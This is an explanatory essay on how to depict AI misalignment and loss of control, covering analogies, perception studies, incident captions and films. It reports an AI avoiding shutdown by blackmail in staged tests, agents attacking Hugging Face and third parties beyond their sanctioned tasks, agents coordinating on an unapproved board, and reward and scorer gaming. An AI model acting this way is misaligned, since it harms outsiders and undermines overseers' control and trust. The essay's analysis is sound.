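"The Sorcerer's Apprentice" illustrates misalignment clearly. The broom has no grudge against the apprentice, and the flood comes from the difference between what he ordered and what he wanted. He also discovers too late that he can't cancel the order, which illustrates loss of control on a small scale. The second broom, created when he splits the first, can represent how easily software is copied.

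In "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", the sorcerer's return misleadingly suggests that an expert somewhere can stop the system, while people who fear loss of control think there may be no such expert. The broom's stupidity is also misleading today, because a modern language model would understand that a person who asks for a bath doesn't want a flooded house. A more typical failure would be a coding agent that is supposed to make a program pass its tests and changes the tests instead. The apprentice's axe fails to stop the broom because of magic, so the story doesn't show a system evading its operators.

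The tale is an incomplete picture of delegation. The apprentice mainly hands over labour, and the only decision he leaves to the broom is when to stop. The tale also leaves out the neighbours, the maker of the spell and any pressure to keep using brooms. A drawing could emphasise the one delegated decision by showing the apprentice asleep with his back to the basin.

A single broom emptying a bucket into a basin that is already overflowing illustrates misalignment better than the famous marching brooms of "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", which look like an invasion and mostly convey menace. Viewers can see that the broom was told to fill the basin, has done so, and is still pouring. Disney's film is in copyright, but anyone may illustrate Goethe's poem.

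### The paperclip maximiser

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a superintelligent machine whose main goal is to make paperclips. In the version Know Your Meme summarises, the machine gets rid of humans and converts everything around it until only paperclips are left.

A machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible always has a reason to make one more, and more clips require more metal, energy and factories. People might switch the machine off or want the metal for something else. Either would mean fewer clips, so the machine has a reason to stop them. This is an example of instrumental convergence. It leads to conflict between machines and people, as in the Terminator films, but it starts from a goal that seems harmless and dull.

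The comparison correctly shows that an intelligent system can lack good sense about what is worth doing, and that a goal can be dangerous without being wicked. But it falsely suggests that someone will give a powerful machine one absurd instruction, and that writing a better one would fix the problem. Developers shape a modern system's behaviour through training, and it can learn something they never specified, like the agent described earlier that went to the coin's old spot. The online forum LessWrong, where people have discussed the idea for years, now prefers the name "squiggle maximiser", partly for this reason. Nobody would ask for squiggles, so the name suggests a goal that emerged from training.

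The paperclip maximiser works much better in words than in pictures, because a drawing of the result shows none of the steps in the argument. A planet covered in paperclips could just as easily illustrate an article about office waste. Know Your Meme mentions the joke that the culprit might be Clippy, the cartoon paperclip that offered help in Microsoft Office. Drawing Clippy with angry eyebrows would show an agent behind the outcome, but it would also suggest hatred, which is not part of Bostrom's thought experiment.

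An illustrator could restore one step by showing what the clips are made of. A row of paperclips bent from a door key, a bicycle spoke and a piece of a park bench would show a machine using up things that people need. With a caption giving the original instruction, this would express misalignment fairly well. It would still say little about delegation, because it leaves out whoever gave the machine its task and the factories. (The game *Universal Paperclips* solves this by having the player make the clips.)

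### What a face adds

The shoggoth has eyes and a smile, and Goethe's apprentice orders the broom to grow legs and a head. These human features make the pictures much quicker to read than a flowchart of the same events. Viewers look for a face, and once they find one, they know who is acting and can often guess what it wants.

People also attribute minds to things without faces. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reviews several explanations, including that evolution may have favoured people who were too quick to see agents, because mistaking a wind-blown bush for a predator does little harm, while overlooking a real predator can be fatal. It also describes the Heider and Simmel animation, in which viewers interpreted moving triangles and circles as characters who chased, fought and fled. Viewers may therefore still attribute a mind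 to an AI system drawn as a plain square instead of a robot, particularly if the square moves.

It can sometimes be reasonable for a picture to show a system as having an aim. Freire and colleagues discuss the philosopher Daniel Dennett's argument that the best way to predict some systems is to treat them as if they had beliefs and desires. A chess player does this when she thinks that the computer "wants" her queen, and she doesn't have to believe that it would enjoy taking it. But drawing the computer with a face makes it hard to show the aim without also suggesting enjoyment.

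Drawing a face on an AI system hides the people who made it, as the humanoid robots in stock images do. Disney's brooms are a useful compromise because they have arms and feet but no faces, so they look purposeful without looking angry. An illustrator can also show a system's aim as a path or dotted line towards a target, and draw faces only on the people who built it or use it.

### Tests of human-like descriptions

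Critics of anthropomorphism usually assume that it changes what people think. Hou, Hao and colleagues tested this in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), with 815 people in the United States between January and May 2026. Each participant read seven or eight pages of article excerpts and answered questions before and afterwards.

Of the participants, 718 read neutral explanations of either language models or recommendation systems, the software that suggests films or products. The researchers wrote two versions of each text, one saying that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do" and the other saying that nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them. The remaining 97 people read unedited warnings about severe risks from AI, which the researchers called the "Doomsday" packet. Their responses showed whether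 one reading session could change opinions at all.

The questions covered responsibility for harm, loss of human control, the replacement of workers, safety testing and AI's overall effect on society. For example, participants said whether they agreed that people might become unable to turn off advanced AI. They also described a chatbot conversation in their own words, so the researchers could see whether participants had picked up human-like language.

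The human-like wording made little difference. Bayes factors compare how well the data fit an effect and no effect. With both technologies combined, they favoured no effect on 12 of 13 outcomes, including loss of control, and were inconclusive on the other. For language models alone, the result on loss of control was inconclusive, so a modest effect remains possible.

By contrast, the warnings made people view AI's effect on society less positively, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change. Participants also seemed less confident in safety testing, though this is harder to interpret because they answered different questions before and after reading. Even for this group, the evidence was inconclusive on whether the warnings made people more worried about losing control of AI.

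Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, changed the message instead of the wording. In their first experiment, in November 2024, some of the 470 participants watched a video of less than five minutes that presented language models as machines, as tools or as companions, and the rest watched nothing. Everyone then rated from 1 to 7 how much language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things, having intentions or feeling tired.

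People who saw the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76, against 2.40 for everyone else. They gave higher ratings for thinking and for a group of capacities that included emotions and intentions, but not for bodily states such as tiredness. Their ratings for that group of capacities still averaged only 2.15, so most of these viewers hardly believed that language models have them. The effect appeared again in August 2025 with 604 new participants.

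Believing more strongly that models have minds did not consistently mean trusting them more. In the first experiment, people who saw the companion video trusted the models' answers less than people who saw the tool video did. In the second, participants answered factual questions with help from a fictitious model and agreed with it about 75 per cent of the time, whichever video they had seen. The machine video seemed to make people more careful when the model contradicted itself. Its viewers agreed with 57 per cent of the inconsistent answers, compared with 62 per cent across all participants.

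The two studies are compatible because they tested different changes. Hou and colleagues changed verbs and phrases in texts that otherwise made the same points, and didn't ask whether AI has a mind. Chen and colleagues gave people a different account of what a language model is. The study of managers that BCG summarised fits this pattern because calling software an employee gives it a new role, which did change whom managers held responsible.

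These experiments tested texts and narrated videos, so they can only suggest what still pictures do. A picture of AI as a smiling friend is perhaps closer to the companion video than to a change of verb, because it changes what kind of thing AI appears to be, so it might make readers somewhat more willing to attribute intentions to AI. But readers may glance at one picture for a second, or see similar pictures every day for years. Neither study supports the claim that one picture of a robot at the top of an article makes people fear losing control, or shows that years of such pictures have no effect.

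### The metaphors people already use

An illustrator also needs to know which metaphors viewers will recognise. Cheng and colleagues asked Americans to complete the phrase "AI is like" and explain their answer. They collected nearly 11,800 usable metaphors between May 2023 and August 2024, then used software and their own judgement to sort them into 20 common types.

The most frequent metaphors for AI were a tool (10 per cent), a brain (10), a search engine (9), an assistant (8) and a robot (8). Genies and other mystical beings made up 4 per cent, children 4, gods 1 and thieves 0.5. The share of metaphors that made AI human-like rose by 34 per cent over the period, as people more often described AI as a teacher, friend or assistant and less often as a computer.

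Robots are therefore much less common in people's own metaphors than in search results for pictures of AI. The assistant metaphor looks more promising for a story about delegation, since people already associate assistants with handing over tasks. One participant also mentioned that a personal assistant "can be prone to making mistakes". An illustrator could draw the assistant's tray filling up while the employer's empties. The drawing would need a caption explaining that the assistant is software, or viewers would see only two office workers.

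A genie can illustrate misalignment because so many stories about wishes end badly, but the illustrator has to show the wish going wrong. People who compared AI to a genie mostly had the genie's powers in mind, so a picture of a lamp alone may make them think of marvels.

Participants in the study were asked how AI works, a question that invites answers about mechanisms more than dangers. They also answered before most people had any experience with AI agents. Someone who has watched an agent send messages on her behalf might choose a different comparison today.

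### Echoes and amplifiers

The most extensive advice on metaphors for AI comes from the FrameWorks Institute, an American non-profit that studies how to communicate about social issues. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI*, published in May 2026, draws on research with more than 8,000 people in the United States: 100 short interviews, six focus groups, a pilot survey of 250 people, and three survey experiments that tested messages on 7,867 adults. The experiments compared the answers of people who had read a short message with those of people who had read nothing.

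In early interviews, the institute tried comparing AI to an amplifier, steroids, a telescope, a film plot, a credit score, a rigged game and a saw that cuts grooves. It now recommends two metaphors for bias: AI "echoes" the biases in its training data, and "amplifies" them when institutions use it widely.

The effects were small. Agreement that biased generative AI causes harm rose by 6.5 per cent among people who read that AI echoes the interests of the powerful. A message about echoes that didn't mention power raised it by only 1.75 per cent, which was not a reliable difference. The explanation of power may therefore account for most of the larger increase. The amplifier metaphor lowered agreement that AI is unbiased by about 4 per cent. Because the comparison group read nothing, these results can't separate the effect of a metaphor from that of the sentences around it. The last survey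 experiment also tested 14 messages on several outcomes, so a few differences could be due to chance.

The institute also advises communicators to define AI as a computer process that finds patterns in data, to explain that it isn't conscious, and to describe the people involved at every stage. The companion toolkit, the FrameWorks Institute's *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026), warns against metaphors in which AI "thinks", "decides" or "knows" on its own. Its most useful suggestion for illustrators is to show who chose the system's purpose, who selected the data and who determines how an organisation uses the results, none of whom appear in the shoggoth image.

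Anyone explaining loss of control should be careful with the rest of the toolkit. The institute counts it as a success that its definitions calmed people who had worried about AI taking over. Participants seemed reassured to hear that AI isn't conscious, but this was no good reason to stop worrying, because the paperclip argument doesn't depend on consciousness. The toolkit also offers the sentence "AI doesn't replace human judgment", but in the loan case a score replaced the bank employee's judgement nearly every time.

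The FrameWorks Institute tested its metaphors only in words, and some would be harder to draw than others. An echo is invisible, but an amplifier has a volume knob, so a picture can show a manager's hand turning it up and remind viewers that somebody could turn it down. That image suits a story about a biased lending score but not one about an agent's goals, because an amplifier only makes a sound louder and doesn't pursue a goal.

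## Showing what real AI systems have done

A recording shows what one AI system did on one occasion, while analogies such as an amplifier or a genie can only suggest what AI systems are like. If the recording includes the instruction the system was given, viewers can see how its behaviour differed from that instruction without needing an analogy. They still have to trust whoever chose the extract, because a system that runs thousands of times will probably do something strange in a few of those runs.

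### The boat that never finished

In 2016 OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. In reinforcement learning, a program tries things out and learns to repeat whatever earns a reward. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the researchers wanted the boat to finish the race quickly. They had assumed that a high score would mean a good race, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course.

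The boat found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way. It scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players.

The clip still circulates. Google's AI laboratory DeepMind (2020) reused it in an article about badly specified goals, and Broadview Press' *Case Study* (2025) turned it into a classroom exercise. It probably lasts because everybody knows the goal of a race, so nobody has to explain the instruction. It probably also helps that a burning boat going in circles is funny and that no one was hurt.

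Without the score, though, the boat in the clip just seems broken. The score has to be visible or in the caption to show that the boat was doing very well by the measure its makers had chosen. Details have also changed as people retold the story. OpenAI describes the reward as the game's own score, while DeepMind describes it as an extra reward meant to help the boat learn to finish. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm and near-harm from AI, files the experiment under "post-deployment", although it took place entirely in a video game.

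The clip shows misalignment but not loss of control, since anyone could have closed the game. Presenters also need to give its date, because the program couldn't read instructions, while agents in 2026 can read theirs and still go beyond them.

### Picturing 1,200 agents

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could break into practice targets. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone, and accidentally gave some of them impossible tasks. Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened.

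METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They seem to have been looking mainly for clues about how the test's automatic scorer worked.

The incident could not be filmed. The record is text, and reading it at ten seconds per message would take more than 190 hours, so any picture of the incident is a selection or a summary. The investigators left much of the reading to AI agents they call "often-unreliable", so a chart that sorts the messages by topic should label its numbers as estimates.

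A timeline is the simplest option. METR's chart of messages per hour begins on the evening of 8 July, peaks on 11 July and falls away by the end of 13 July. It shows how fast the activity grew, but it covers only the agents. Willison adds what people knew in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that autonomous agents had attacked it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day, but didn't realise until 20 July that its own agents were responsible.

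A designer could draw three rows, one each for the agents, Hugging Face and OpenAI. The agents' row would be crowded from 8 to 13 July. OpenAI's row would not show the connection until a week after the last serious attack, and for a story about control, that week matters at least as much as the peak.

Another METR chart gives each agent its own line, which changes colour when the agent first finds the board, writes on it and joins the attack. Readers can see hundreds of agents joining separately, which a single rising curve would hide. Of 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began, over 90 per cent quickly took part.

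A map could instead show agents as dots and messages as lines between them. With 1,200 dots and tens of thousands of lines, it would be a tangle, so a clearer map would follow one task through three or four agents, with the rest in grey behind them. Putting the best-known coordinator in the middle would suggest a mastermind, but METR estimates that this agent sent about 10 per cent of the assignments on the board while it was active.

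Illustrations do need to show the scale. Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that she had expected to find a few agents that had broken out separately. If the word "agents" misled her, it will probably mislead newspaper readers too, and a field of 1,200 dots would correct that impression immediately.

An annotated excerpt shows viewers the behaviour most directly, but it is also the easiest format to misread. METR's opening illustration shows an agent discovering the board and joining the attack, with three quotations from chains of thought, the text models write while working through a problem. METR states in the caption that the quotations come from different agents, so if someone crops the caption, they will look like one agent's story. METR also added bold type for emphasis, and it paraphrased some passages because OpenAI allowed it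 only thirty direct quotations. It marks the paraphrases with curly brackets, which a newspaper's designer might well remove as clutter.

One agent wrote "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board" when it found the other agents. Editors will want to quote the line, but it gives the agent a personality as quickly as a cartoon face would. An excerpt should therefore include the agent's task and its next action, so that viewers can judge the agent by more than its tone.

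### How news outlets pictured it

The first reports appeared before anyone outside the companies knew whose agents were involved. *Hugging Face* (Gil, 2026), an article on the technology site Gizmodo, carried a stock photograph of a hacker in a hoodie. The photograph suggests a criminal trying to rob Hugging Face, but the agents belonged to another company that was running a test. The Decoder's *Hugging Face says an AI agent hacked its infrastructure* used an AI-generated picture and credited the software that made it. Readers can see from the credit where the picture came from, but the picture is not evidence of what happened.

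Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) listed the findings under headings such as "They built an organization" and "They sacrificed their own". The second refers to experiments in which agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. "Sacrificed" makes this sound like death in battle, so an illustrator who read only the heading would draw a very different picture from one who had read the report.

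A website called *The Hugging Face Incident* shows agents as dots on a dark field, with a series of shrinking numbers: 1,200 broke out, 700 attacked, 20 wondered whether it was wrong, 3 considered warning humans, and none did. The sequence is gripping without using images of robots. The first two numbers are estimates of how many agents took part, while the 20 and the 3 count passages found in the transcripts, so the true figures for those two could be higher. The site adds "that we know of" to the 20. Drawing the last few dots with a dashed outline would distinguish the counts from the estimates.

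The cover picture of Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* is closer to what happened than the hoodie. It shows Hugging Face's mascot as a yellow paper figure behind four transparent barriers, with an orange path crossing them. Viewers can see that something passed limits that were supposed to hold, but not where the path began. Adding OpenAI's name at the start of the path would fix this.

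### Ten squares out of 122

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the volunteer who reviewed it. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

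XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) put the worst case in its headline, above a picture of an AI defence system facing a red threat. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* gave the number of runs in the body of the article, but a reader who stopped at the headline would not know whether the agents went rogue in one run or in all of them.

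A designer could draw 122 small squares, one for each run, and colour 10 of them, about 8 per cent. Colouring 19 would be wrong, because several actions came from the same run, and AISI traces most of them to one agent's sustained effort. An honest designer could also choose other percentages.

| What the picture counts | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Runs of any model with an unsanctioned action | 10 of 122 | 8% |
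| Runs of Mythos 5, an Anthropic model | 9 of 43 | 21% |
| Runs of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model | 1 of 35 | 3% |
| Runs of the other five models | 0 of 44 | 0% |

Grouping the squares by model would show all four rows at once. It would also keep readers from treating 8 per cent as a property of AI in general, when the figure depends on how often AISI happened to run each model.

An even higher figure appeared in October. Anthropic restarted the worst run many times from one point in its transcript, and Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of these replays, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Three other models did so in 0 to 13 per cent. The 83 per cent figure doesn't contradict the 21 per cent, because the replays started from a point Anthropic had chosen in a run that had already gone wrong. A chart showing both figures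 would be misleading without this explanation.

The grid can also mislead in the other direction, because its 112 blank squares are reassuring. Few people would fly with an airline that had a serious accident on one flight in 122, and a rare event can be the most important result of a test. The best layout may be the full grid with a line from the worst square to a short account of that run, so that readers see both severity and frequency.

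The caption also has to include the test conditions, which made the behaviour more likely. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, and it had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs a faulty prompt made the agent believe that no permitted solution existed, although in others agents exceeded the limits even with the information they needed. A caption could read:

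"Each square is one test of an AI agent. The 10 coloured squares are tests in which the agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. The UK AI Security Institute (July 2026) tested seven models with internet access on and the developers' anti-hacking filters off. The agents had no specific instruction to leave outsiders alone. The institute found no resulting harm."

### When the scene is staged

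AISI's agents contacted real people in an artificial exercise, but in Anthropic's 2025 blackmail experiments the people were invented too. Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Misalignment*, gave models control of email at a fictional company. A model would learn from the messages that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon, and that he was having an affair. The researchers deliberately left it few ways to protect its goal other than blackmail, but nobody told it to blackmail him. Claude Opus 4 did so in 96 of 100 runs. The researchers tested 16 models from several developers, and most resorted to blackmail at least sometimes.

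Anthropic illustrated an early demonstration with screenshots of the model reading the emails and writing its threat. The screenshots are excellent material because viewers can follow the behaviour step by step in a program they use every day, but that familiarity also makes them look like evidence from a real office. TechCrunch had already covered an earlier version of the test under the headline *Anthropic's new AI model turns to blackmail when engineers try to take it offline*, which could give the impression that engineers had really tried to take the model offline and received a threat.

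Critics object that viewers mistake such a test for a real incident. Some also doubt how much the tests prove. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield and colleagues (2025) compare research on scheming AI to attempts to teach apes language in the 1960s and 1970s, when researchers read too much into striking anecdotes.

The researchers reply that they stage such scenes to find failures before they happen in real use, where they said they had seen no evidence of this behaviour. They also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of the runs where it stated the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it stated it was a test. So the model did not behave badly just because it recognised a test, though its statements may not be a reliable guide to what affected its behaviour.

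The incidents of 2026 have strengthened the researchers' case. Anthropic published the transcript of another incident, in which Mythos 5 put a malicious package in a public software library. The model repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. When the researchers edited the transcript to make that evidence clearer, the model still took offensive actions. A viewer may make the opposite mistake and think a test was a real event.

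AISI found something similar when it recreated its own incident in simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model reasons that its surroundings are simulated. This is a good reason to publish pictures of staged tests, but not to hide that they were staged. The Indian Express' headline, *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, sounds like a report of a series of new attacks, although the follow-up took place in simulations. Axios' headline, *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), makes the setting clear with the words "during testing".

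Photographs of car crash tests are hard to mistake for real accidents because the dummy and the markings on the car are in plain view. An illustrator could make it just as clear that the blackmail test was staged by drawing the office as a stage set, with the researchers at the edge holding the script. With a screenshot, the words "staged test, invented people" belong inside the image, so they remain when someone copies it without the caption.

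### Writing the caption

A caption for recorded behaviour should give five facts:

- **The system.** "An AI" makes one model stand for all of them. In the Hugging Face case the agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and one that OpenAI had not released, so naming only the famous one would also be wrong.
- **The date of the behaviour.** AISI's agents acted in July, its first report came out in August and its follow-up in October. A reader who sees only the October date may think it happened again.
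- **The setting.** This includes whether it was a test, whether the people were real and which safeguards were off.
- **The frequency.** A count needs a total, such as 10 of 122 runs. The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face don't give a rate for such attacks, because they all took part in the same one. If nobody knows how often something happens, the caption should admit it.
- **Who gave the instructions, and what they were.** OpenAI told its agents to break into practice targets, not into Hugging Face. Without this, some viewers will assume that a person ordered the attack and others that the agents started hacking unprompted.

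All five fit in a caption under one of the blackmail screenshots. If the screenshot shows a typical run, the caption could read: "Claude Opus 4 threatens a fictional executive in a test Anthropic staged in 2025. It did so in 96 of 100 runs. Researchers wrote the emails and left it few alternatives, but did not tell it to blackmail anyone."

A phone screen may have room for only a few words. They should describe the setting first, because a viewer who doesn't know that the executive is invented will misunderstand the rest of the picture.

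## Films, scenarios and games about AI risk

A screenshot of a staged test shows only what happened during the test. Scriptwriters and game designers can show what might happen if nobody read the threatening email, or if the next model hid its plans better.

Films can also make a slow process easier to follow by giving the audience a sequence of events, people to care about and a moment of choice. On a chart, the official whose software settles 3,960 of her 4,000 benefit applications would be part of a falling line. In a film, she could have a manager who wants the backlog gone by Friday, a colleague who objects, and an "approve all" button, which she first presses at ten to six because her son is waiting outside.

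The moment of choice is partly invented, because a gradual loss of control may not have one. A writer could reflect this by having a character press the same button every evening until neither she nor the audience thinks of it as a choice.

### Why detail can mislead

Each added detail makes a story easier to imagine but less likely to come true exactly as told. People often overlook the second effect and judge two events together to be more likely than one of them alone, a mistake called the conjunction fallacy. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this at a forecasting conference, where most of the participants were professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the next year at 0.14 per cent on average. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade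 Poland and that relations would be suspended at 0.47 per cent. The second estimate should have been lower, because that scenario also requires an invasion.

Viewers may overestimate how likely a film's plot about AI is because each step seems likely. If a plot has ten steps, and each is 80 per cent likely once the previous ones have happened, the whole plot has a chance of about 11 per cent. Viewers who spot one implausible step may also dismiss the risk altogether, although there could be other routes to the same ending.

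Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI, raise a related objection. They cite the philosopher Alfred Nordmann's complaint that "if and then" scenarios shorten the "if", so that people start by discussing what to do if something happens and end up treating it as something to expect.

### *Slaughterbots*

*Slaughterbots* is an eight-minute film that the Future of Life Institute and the computer scientist Stuart Russell released in November 2017, during United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. In the film, a chief executive presents a palm-sized drone that recognises faces and carries a small explosive charge. He demonstrates it on a mannequin and promises that 25 million dollars' worth of the drones could kill half a city. Unknown attackers then use such drones to murder politicians and student activists. At the end, Russell appears as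 himself and warns that the technology already exists.

Russell told Crowder (2017) that he wanted to make *Slaughterbots* because officials misunderstood the danger. A senior American defence official had assured him that autonomous weapons would not take over the world like Skynet, but Russell was not worried about that. He also refuses interviews unless the journalist agrees not to use a picture of the Terminator, which Danny Fortson calls "a tad ironic" from the man behind the film.

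The film illustrates machine targeting by showing what the human still does. In Brimelow's account, *The short film 'Slaughterbots' depicts a dystopian future of killer drones*, the sales pitch is to "characterize" the enemy, release the swarm and rest easy. A person writes a description, and the drones find whoever fits it. As with the credit score in the loan case, nobody considers the individual before the decision takes effect. The executive presents this as an advantage. In a speech quoted in The Next Web's *This fictional video about AI-powered weapons*, he complains that people get emotional and disobey orders, and wants the weapons to make the decisions.

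The size of the swarm also explains why an attacker would delegate the killing to machines. Russell told Crowder that an attacker with a few dozen drones may as well use human pilots, but one with tens of thousands cannot. Still, the film shows delegation and misuse rather than AI outside anyone's control, since the drones apparently do what the attackers want.

Paul Scharre, an expert on military technology, called the film effective propaganda but a miserable failure as an argument, in CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017). Mind Matters (2018) quotes his list of what the plot assumes:

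- Governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction.
- No effective defence against them exists.
- Governments cannot keep them away from terrorists.
- Terrorists can launch large coordinated attacks.

Scharre thought these assumptions ranged from questionable to fanciful, and that something as simple as chicken wire could stop the smallest drones. He also doubted that a treaty would stop terrorists from building crude versions. Anyone planning a film about AI risk could list its assumptions before shooting and decide which ones to defend on screen.

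Russell and three colleagues replied in January 2018. *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018), a blog post, quotes their main argument that a few people can launch an essentially unlimited number of weapons if the weapons need no individual supervision. They added that small lethal drones, such as the Switchblade, were already in mass production. The Switchblade has a wingspan of 0.6 metres and is much larger than the drone in the film. On the treaty, Russell pointed out to Crowder that recipes for chemical weapons are easy to find, yet an international ban has kept countries from mass-producing them.

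The two sides were partly arguing about different things. Scharre judged whether the plot would happen, while Russell and his colleagues defended a general claim about scale that the plot was meant to illustrate. That claim could be true even if terrorists never acquire a swarm.

Fiction also makes it unclear whether a claim is a character's boast or the film-makers' opinion. In the film, the executive says that nothing can stop his drones. When Crowder asked whether this was just salesmanship, Russell replied, "Well, of course, he would say that—wouldn't he?" He added that he knew of no effective countermeasures himself. Viewers cannot easily tell what is real either. Crowder assumed that the drone on stage was remote-controlled, but it was entirely computer-generated.

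The film *Slaughterbots* had over two million views within weeks. In *Slaughterbots Sequel Warns of Widespread Proliferation of Lethal AI* (2021), the Future of Life Institute, which made the film, claimed more than 70 million views and answered the charge of implausibility by saying that such weapons had since appeared on the battlefield. Later wars have given some support to both the film and its critics. Armies now use small explosive drones in huge numbers, but human pilots fly most of them, and soldiers hang nets over roads to stop them.

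In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Robots Kill*, Scharre says that a human is always involved at some level, and that the technology changes the level. The film's best scene, the sales pitch, shows this change and would work without the massacres.

### *Writing Doom* and the contest it won

Suzy Shepherd's short film *Writing Doom* (2024) takes place in a room where television writers have to make a superintelligent AI the villain of their next season, and it does not show a disaster. They ask why the AI would want to harm anyone and how it could, and a new colleague with a doctorate in machine learning answers. The writers have the same problem as anyone who illustrates AI risk, so the ideas they reject can show the audience what is wrong with the usual depictions of it.

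The setting also helps convey uncertainty, because characters can disagree and raise objections that a narrator might skip. But Shepherd wrote both sides, and the character who explains the danger is the only expert. A sceptical researcher at the table would have made the argument fairer and perhaps the film better. The film is also mostly talk, so it explains why a system might resist control more than it shows people giving control away.

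Future of Life Institute's *Superintelligence Imagined* (2024) reports over 180 entries to a contest that asked entrants to explain what superintelligence is and how it might threaten humanity, with a grand prize of 20,000 dollars. Nine judges scored the entries on how well they conveyed the risks, on scientific accuracy and on how easily they could reach a wide audience, with the first counting most. The contest question assumed that there was a risk, though the brief linked to arguments against it. The grand prize reflects what the judges thought would work and does not measure what an audience learned.

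Another winner, Karl von Wendt's *The Great Plan*, comes closer to illustrating delegation. A president announces a plan to a cheering crowd, and the people who have to carry it out wonder why it needs so many data centres and why nobody may ask questions. The story never reveals what the plan is for. This is a neat way to show, without a robot, people approving something they don't understand.

One judge struggled to stay engaged with an 80-minute animated film, and another thought a 34-minute video could be cut by more than half without losing much substance.

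### *AI 2027*

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, an online scenario told almost month by month. A fictional company called OpenBrain uses AI agents to speed up its own AI research. At first its researchers direct the agents. By the summer of 2027 the researchers wake up each morning to another week's worth of progress, made mostly by AI, and soon few of them can contribute anything useful.

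AI 2027 is a good way to show control slipping, because the researchers in the scenario still come to work and have the authority to stop. But each generation of AI agents helps to build and check the next, so people increasingly rely on AI to assess whether AI is safe. Then evidence emerges that the latest system, Agent-4, is misaligned, and a committee has to decide whether to keep using it while a Chinese rival is only months behind.

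The reader can choose between two endings. In one, the committee carries on, and AI systems gradually take over the economy and kill nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, people restrict Agent-4 and build systems whose reasoning they can follow. Humanity survives, but a small group ends up with enormous power.

The branch shows readers that the outcome isn't fixed. But it comes late, so both endings share everything before it, including the arrival in 2027 of AI that outperforms human researchers. Readers may mistake two political responses to one technical forecast for the full range of possible futures. An earlier branch in which progress stalls would help correct that impression.

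In *AI 2027*, a panel beside the text updates as the reader scrolls, showing figures such as how many copies of the AI are running and how fast they work. *Narrative visualizations*, by Fansher, Walls and colleagues, describes a similar combination of story and data as a way to balance the strengths of static charts, interactive simulations and emotional anecdotes. That paper deals with real risks that accumulate, using Covid-19 as its example, whereas most of the numbers in *AI 2027* are invented for the plot, so the panel can make a guess look like a measurement. Dashed outlines would help here too.

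*AI 2027* had almost a million visitors in its first few weeks, by its authors' count. Vice President JD Vance said in a May 2025 interview that he had read it. In July 2025 the YouTube channel AI in Context, run by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, adapted it as *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*, which has millions of views. The presenter pauses the story to explain ideas such as misalignment, and afterwards discusses how seriously to take the scenario. The pauses are useful because a viewer absorbed in a plot is unlikely to stop and check its assumptions. But the video plays both endings in a fixed order, so viewers can't choose between them as readers can.

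Much of the criticism of *AI 2027* was about its concreteness. The pseudonymous writer titotal examined the model behind its dates and found that one version predicted a rapid breakthrough almost regardless of how capable AI was at the start. titotal had no objection to rough models in general, but objected to people basing life decisions on them. The title can also make the forecast seem more confident than it was. At publication, Kokotajlo considered 2027 the most likely single year for the breakthrough, but his median was 2028, and some of his co-authors expected it later.

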